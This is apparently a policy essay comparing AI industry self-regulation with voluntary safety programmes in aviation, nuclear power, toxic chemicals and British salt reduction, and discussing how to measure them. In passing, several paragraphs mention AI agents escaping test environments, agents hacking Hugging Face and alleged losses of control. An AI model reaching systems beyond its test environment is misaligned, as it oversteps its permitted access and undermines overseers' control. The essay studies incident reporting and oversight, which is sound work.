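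Even the shutdown did not change the company's attitude at once. The company asked INPO to set up a panel of industry advisers, then sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. In September 1987, managers told the NRC that the problems lay mainly at the plant, although INPO and the advisers had told them that headquarters was at fault. When INPO's inspectors returned in October with more criticism, the chief executive asked why they were raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised. INPO also had to argue for access to the company's internal investigation records.

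INPO's persistence eventually had an effect. The NRC rejected the company's explanation, and Pate wrote to the board to tell it what its managers would not. Both the chief executive and Austin left the company that year. INPO understood the company's management well, and the NRC had the power to keep the plant closed until the company responded.

INPO gave Peach Bottom its worst rating more than a year before the shutdown, but it did not tell the plant's neighbours, who had the most at stake. Confidentiality may be worth accepting in exchange for candour if a company acts on private warnings. If the company doesn't, someone needs to tell the regulator or the public.

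### How far the comparison with AI holds

Simpson and colleagues draw eight lessons for AI, four from each industry. They make five recommendations to industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum and two to national regulators. They want companies to contribute their expertise and resources to reducing risk without taking on excessive burdens. This aim seems reasonable, but aviation and nuclear power had several advantages that AI only partly shares.

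Aviation and nuclear power had licensing, whereas no American developer needs a licence to train or release an AI model. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, proposes a federal regulator that would set minimum safety standards and could intervene in an emergency, subject to court review. The European Commission's powers are closer to the NRC's, since it can have a model withdrawn from the market. The standards body that leading American developers discussed in 2026 would resemble INPO, but with no equivalent of the NRC to enforce safety rules. Programmes in industries without a licensing regulator may be a better guide to how such a body would perform.

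Accidents are also easier to see in aviation than in AI. An airline cannot hide a crash, but an AI agent that escapes from a test may leave no trace outside the company. The public heard about several of the 2026 hacking incidents because developers chose to disclose them. An aviation analyst would treat the losses of control alleged in California's suit against OpenAI as near misses and look for patterns in them. AI developers probably have plenty of incident data for a programme like CAST, but most of it stays inside each company.

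AI also lacks agreed measures of safety. Aviation officials disagreed about whether to count accidents per flight or per hour, but they agreed on what an accident was. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) observes that there is less agreement on what an AI evaluation should measure than on airworthiness standards, and that rapid progress keeps changing what tests before release need to cover. A goal of cutting risk by 80 per cent would not work for AI developers, because nobody could tell whether they had met it. Developers could start by counting specific events, such as how often agents reach systems outside their test environment. This would miss some serious dangers, as did CAST's first study, which covered ten crashes.

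AI developers most resemble nuclear utilities in that one company's accident can hurt them all. Three Mile Island damaged the reputation of every nuclear utility, and a disaster caused by one AI model would probably bring stricter rules for all developers. The White House accord, which followed the summer's hacking incidents, suggests that some developers already see their interests this way. But a developer can also win customers when a rival makes a mistake. Most American nuclear utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they lost little by helping each other.

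Airlines share safety data even though they compete. The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) argues that AI companies should likewise not compete on safety. Sharing safety data is harder for AI developers, because a detailed account of a near miss may reveal what an unreleased model can do. Some also fear that cooperating with rivals would attract competition authorities' attention. Governments could reduce this worry by publishing guidance on what cooperation they allow.

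Those who think the comparison still holds can point to practices that airlines adopted before the FAA required them. For example, many airlines already had formal programmes for finding and reducing risks when the FAA issued a rule in 2015 requiring them. AI companies could likewise develop good practices first, and governments could require them later. But the FAA was already inspecting those airlines while they experimented. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* calls such regimes imperfect analogies but useful examples of mature institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers already study incident reporting in aviation and nuclear power as a model for reporting AI accidents and near misses.

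Incident reporting is probably the best part to copy first. It doesn't require a licensing system or an agreed measure of overall safety, and governments already have AI bodies that could collect the reports, as NASA does for aviation. The British and American testing institutes understand the technology and cannot punish a company. Their lack of enforcement power is a weakness when a developer refuses them access to a model, but it would make companies more willing to admit mistakes to them.

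They could not promise immunity, however, because other authorities enforce the law. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and California sued the company about four months later. The suit may well be justified, but it may lead other developers' lawyers to advise against disclosure. To encourage reporting, the FAA protected people who reported promptly, unless they had been grossly negligent or had wilfully disregarded safety. California's attorney general could offer AI developers similar terms.

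## Measured results of voluntary programmes on toxic chemicals and salt

Every large American airline took part in CAST, so researchers had no large airlines outside the programme to compare them with. There is better evidence on voluntary programmes for toxic chemicals and salt. American factories have had to report their toxic releases since 1987, whether or not they joined a programme, and British surveys estimate how much salt people eat by testing their urine. Researchers could therefore measure pollution and diets instead of relying on what companies chose to say about themselves, but no comparable figures exist yet for AI.

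### Why meeting a target proves little

Suppose an industry releases 100 tonnes of a toxic chemical in 1988, and releases fall by 8 tonnes a year because new equipment wastes less. In 1991, when releases are already down to 76 tonnes, the government invites companies to halve their 1988 releases by 1995. Releases in 1995 are 44 tonnes, which beats the target, but they would have been 44 tonnes without the programme. If they had fallen to 40 tonnes instead, only 4 tonnes of the 60-tonne reduction since 1988 could be credited to the programme.

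The three-year head start is realistic. The main American programme on toxic chemicals began in 1991 and counted cuts from 1988. In May 2010, 16 food manufacturers agreed to sell a trillion fewer calories a year by 2012 than they had in 2007, according to *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*, a review of such schemes. Any cuts since 2007 counted towards the promise.

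Researchers can estimate what would have happened without the programme by extending the earlier trend, which works only if nothing else changed when the programme began. They can also compare companies that joined with companies that did not, but the two groups may differ from the start. A company already planning a cleaner factory has good reason to join and take the credit, while a heavy polluter may join for protection.

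The comparison also fails if the programme affects companies that did not join. If companies promise cuts because they fear a law, those that stayed out fear the same law, and both groups may cut by the same amount. Researchers would then find no difference between the groups, even though the threat of a law had led both to make cuts.

### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 high-priority chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995, and encouraged them to do so by using less of the chemicals. Few of the invited companies joined, but those that did accounted for much of the pollution, according to *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, an article in *Resources*, the magazine of an American research institute.

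The EPA offered participants little beyond public recognition. Innes and Sam (2008) quote its assurance that the programme was "enforcement neutral", meaning that a company would get no extra scrutiny for staying out and no leniency for joining. Releases of the 17 chemicals had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule.

Economists disagree about how much of this the programme caused. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, estimated which kinds of chemical company joined, so that they could allow for differences between participants and non-participants. After this adjustment, participants still cut their toxic releases by more than non-participants did, though by less than the programme's goals.

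Vidovic and Khanna (2007; a different Khanna), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, came to the opposite conclusion. They studied invited companies from 19 industry groups and found that the programme may have attracted some of the heaviest polluters, but they attributed the fall in emissions between 1991 and 1995 to an independent trend.

The two teams used different samples, but their results seem to differ mainly because they treated the passage of time differently. Innes and Sam report that the programme's effect disappears once the analysis includes time effects, which account for anything that changes emissions at all companies in a given year.

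In a made-up example, ten identical companies each release 100 units in the first year, 90 in the second and 80 in the third, whether or not they join the programme. Two of them belong to it in the first year, five in the second and eight in the third. Averaged over the three years, members release 86 units and non-members 94, so the programme appears to cut releases by 8 units per company. But in any single year, members and non-members release the same amount. The average for members is lower only because more companies belong in the later years, when every company releases less.

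There were other reasons for emissions to fall. Two of the 17 chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, damage the ozone layer, and governments were already phasing them out under an international treaty. Publicity had an effect too. Resources reports that after an advertisement named major polluters, companies featured prominently in it went to the EPA and promised to improve. By the late 1980s, many companies that had never been environmental leaders were taking a more active approach.

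But time effects can also hide a real benefit. If the programme led a supplier to develop a safer solvent that non-members also bought, the improvement would appear as part of the general trend. Vidovic and Khanna's result is therefore stronger evidence that joining made little difference than that the programme had no effect.

Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, used more detailed data and again found that participants cut their releases significantly faster. The effect was weaker when they used data on which companies had joined, perhaps because a company that joins does not necessarily change all its plants.

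The programme probably helped somewhat, at least at some plants, but most of the halving would likely have happened without it. A 2007 review in Resources of several voluntary programmes also concluded that "truly convincing evidence of dramatic environmental improvements is lacking". It found voluntary programmes hard to recommend where the public wants a major change in behaviour.

### Responsible Care without outside checks

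Unlike the 33/50 programme, Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own code, had no numerical targets in the United States. The industry's trade association adopted it there in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so even a careful company suffered for its rivals' accidents.

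All members of the association had to adopt the code, which included more than 100 management practices. But each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. A member of the association's board called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for failing to comply.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the code worked anyway. They followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic is much more toxic than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each plant's releases from its size and line of business, and scored the plant on how far its actual releases were above or below the prediction.

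Companies that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was modest, about a ninth of a standard deviation in companies' yearly improvement, and it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. That comparison is a weak test because it relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. But the estimate remained slightly negative, so the study gives good reason to doubt that the code helped its members and only weak evidence that it slowed their improvement.

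King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the code began. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, after allowing for differences such as size, while members' rate rose by only about 2 points. Non-members may have cleaned up because the code drew attention to them. If so, Responsible Care did some good, but mostly at companies that had not joined it.

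Joining may also have helped poor performers avoid scrutiny and blame. When every member displays the same code, outsiders find it harder to tell which ones are careful. A member that has an accident can also say it was following accepted practice.

An explanation more favourable to members is that they looked dirtier than other companies only because they reported their emissions more carefully in 1990. In that case, they would have had fewer easy cuts left to make. King and Lenox accept that this is possible, and their models explain only a small part of why some companies improved more than others.

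Over the whole period, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half while it was adopting Responsible Care. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox gave other reasons for the progress, mainly public pressure and more efficient production. If the industry had told the public only about the fall in emissions and its timing, the statement would have been true, but most people would have credited the code.

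In the same article, a defender of the programme replied that the industry had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. King is not a neutral judge of that, but the industry did move in the direction the study recommended. The study's data end in 1996, so its findings apply only to the version of the code that had no outside checks.

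### Two ways to cut salt

Britain ran a strict voluntary salt programme for the food industry, followed by a loose one. In 2003, the Food Standards Agency, a public body independent of the industry, set out to cut average salt intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 grams by 2010. Most of the salt in British diets comes from processed food, so meeting the target depended largely on manufacturers changing their recipes.

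The agency published targets for 85 types of food in 2006. It tracked salt levels in products through a databank and people's salt intake through repeated urine surveys. Between 2004 and 2011, salt levels fell by 57 per cent in breakfast cereals and by 25 per cent in sweet biscuits, according to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"*, a comparison of British and Australian programmes. The agency also ran a campaign to persuade people to eat less salt, and the share of adults who said they were trying to rose from 34 to 43 per cent.

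In March 2011, a new government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies and other organisations in England chose from a list of health pledges. By April 2015, 781 organisations had signed up. *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, a later analysis, reports that 16 of the 21 members of the group overseeing the Deal came from industry.

| | Food Standards Agency, 2003–2010 | Responsibility Deal, from 2011 |
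|---|---|---|
| Who set the salt targets | The agency | Companies, after the agency's last targets ran out in 2012 |
| Who checked progress | The agency, which published the results | The Department of Health, mostly from companies' own yearly reports |
| What might follow failure | Ministers repeatedly threatened regulation | No stated penalty |
| Yearly fall in men's salt intake | 0.20 g a day | 0.11 g a day |
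| Yearly fall in women's salt intake | 0.12 g a day | 0.07 g a day |

The last two rows come from a 2019 study by Anthony Laverty and colleagues. They used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend to the years before a change and another to the years after it, and tests whether they differ. In 2000–01, men in England ate an average of 10.5 grams of salt a day and women ate 8.0 grams. Both averages fell steadily until 2010, then fell only a little more than half as fast.

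After four years at the slower rate, men would be eating about 0.36 grams more salt a day than if the earlier trend had continued, and women 0.2 grams more. These amounts are tiny for one person but could matter across a country. Laverty and colleagues simulated the English population and attributed about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer to the slowdown between 2011 and 2018. They projected another 26,000 and 3,800 cases by 2025 if the policy did not change.

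These numbers are much less certain than the slowdown. The estimates assume salt intake would have kept falling in a straight line. If the decline had tapered off as companies ran out of easy cuts, the extra cases of cardiovascular disease would drop to 6,100 for the first period and 14,000 for the second. Alun Hughes of University College London called the straight-line assumption plausible but "impossible to verify" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*. Tom Sanders of King's College London thought the claimed benefits of eating less salt "extraordinarily high" for such a small change, and doubted the link with stomach cancer.

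Even the slowdown is based on limited data. The main analysis used five surveys, only two of which (2011 and 2014) fell in the period of the Deal, and the 2011 survey took place in the Deal's first year. The study reports the difference between the trends before and after the change as highly significant, but their confidence intervals overlap. For men, the interval is 0.12 to 0.29 grams a year before the change and 0.06 to 0.15 after it. A check with yearly data from another survey gave similar results, but some groups in that survey had as few as six people.

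The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the Deal caused the slowdown. Companies were still working towards the agency's targets until 2012, which suggests that weaker targets were not the whole explanation. Closer checking and the ministers' threats had also ended, and the data cannot separate the effects of these changes.

### How much of the Deal was new

Separate evidence suggests that the Deal added little. In *Has a public-private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) read the plans that organisations submitted when they signed five of the Deal's food pledges, including the one on salt, and judged whether the Deal could have prompted each planned action. Two people rated each plan independently, and a third helped to settle disagreements. The researchers took the plans at face value, which tended to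 favour the Deal.

The plans listed 312 actions. Knai and colleagues judged that the Deal had probably prompted 82 of them (26 per cent) and might have prompted another 116 (37 per cent). Organisations had already completed or begun the remaining 114. Nearly half of the organisations that signed the salt pledge planned to change their recipes, but the researchers credited the Deal with none of these plans.

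This method depends on what companies chose to write. A company might describe a new project as a long-standing one to look like a leader, though the researchers thought companies were unlikely to have played down their achievements. The Department of Health, which ran the Deal, also funded the research, so it is hard to accuse the researchers of pleasing their sponsor.

Voluntary action on salt may still have been useful, despite this finding. Much of the work companies already had under way in 2011 had presumably begun under the Food Standards Agency, when officials were watching them and threatening to regulate. Results credited to the Deal may therefore have come from the earlier programme.

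Knai and colleagues also tried to find out whether organisations had carried out their plans, but too many progress reports were missing or vague. The department told them that each organisation's report for 2014 had overwritten its report for 2013. On the salt pledge, the gaps were so large that the researchers could not tell how many targets companies had met over time.

Britain still has not reached the goal the agency set for 2010. Men eat an average of 8.4 grams of salt a day and women 6.8, according to The George Institute's *Lower-Sodium Salt Substitutes* (2026), which describes progress as stalled.

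### When companies police themselves

The salt programmes suggest that close monitoring and a threat of regulation work well together, but in those programmes the two changed at the same time. Short and Toffel (2010) examined them separately in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*. They studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and asked which of the plants that had promised to police themselves did so.

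Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were also less likely to follow through, which suggests that self-regulation may not reform the worst offenders.

The result on threats seems to contradict the economic theory of voluntary agreements, in which companies make and keep promises because they fear a law. One likely explanation is that when a regulator threatens a particular plant, its managers make a promise only to be left alone. The threat of an industry-wide law, like the one British ministers made over salt, does not single out any company. Regulators probably also threaten the plants they already distrust, and the statistics may not fully adjust for that.

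Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Their results give public bodies a reason to put more effort into monitoring companies that have signed than into pressing reluctant ones to sign.

### What carries over to AI

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required factories to report their emissions. They warn that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible". AI is currently one of those industries, because most of what outsiders know about developers' safety work comes from the developers. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) also used the compulsory emissions data, citing evidence that companies' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas cuts were strategically biased.

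The incident reports that developers must now send to California and the European Commission could become a rough equivalent of the emissions data. But the public cannot read most of them, and the reporting duties began only in 2025 and 2026. Nobody collected comparable figures before the White House commitments of 2023 or the Seoul commitments of 2024, so researchers cannot compare incidents before and after to measure what those commitments changed.

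Unlike aviation, AI also has no agreed measure of safety. Even for toxic chemicals, measures can differ widely. King and Lenox's toxicity weights had a correlation of only 0.43 with a newer EPA scale and 0.13 with one from Purdue University, where 1 would be perfect agreement, although using the Purdue scale did not change their findings. But everyone agreed that releasing less of these chemicals was better, whereas an AI programme could reduce the number of incidents without making a catastrophe any less likely.

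Incidents are the easiest to count, but the counts can mislead. A developer that starts monitoring its agents properly will find more escapes than one that doesn't look, just as members of Responsible Care may have seemed dirtier because they reported more carefully. A monitor would need to know how hard each company was looking before it could tell whether a rise in reported incidents meant that more were happening.

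The AI industry also has too few developers for the kind of comparison economists made in the chemical industry. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 companies, most of them outside the programme. Only 20 companies signed the Seoul commitments, and they include most of the leading Western developers, so the non-signatories make a poor comparison group.

Extending an earlier trend, as the salt study did, is more promising, but it requires measurements that begin before the next promise takes effect. For example, a public body could record how many days each developer spends testing a new model and what share of its internal agents it monitors. If companies then promised to do better, researchers could check whether the figures improved faster than before. These figures measure conduct, so an improvement would not prove that anyone was safer, but people who disagree about catastrophic risk could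 still agree on them.

Evaluating voluntary programmes is also slow. Khanna and Damon's study appeared eight years after the 33/50 programme began, and economists were still revising their conclusions about its effects 13 years after that. Governments cannot wait that long to judge an AI pledge, since developers now replace their leading models within months.

Knai and colleagues' method is probably the easiest to copy, because it requires only documents and careful readers. When a company signs a pledge, a public body could ask it to list what it already does, what it has already planned and what it will do only because of the pledge. Wang and colleagues proposed something similar for AI, but companies would report after six months. Asking at the start would be better, because companies have less opportunity to present old projects as new ones before they have done the work.
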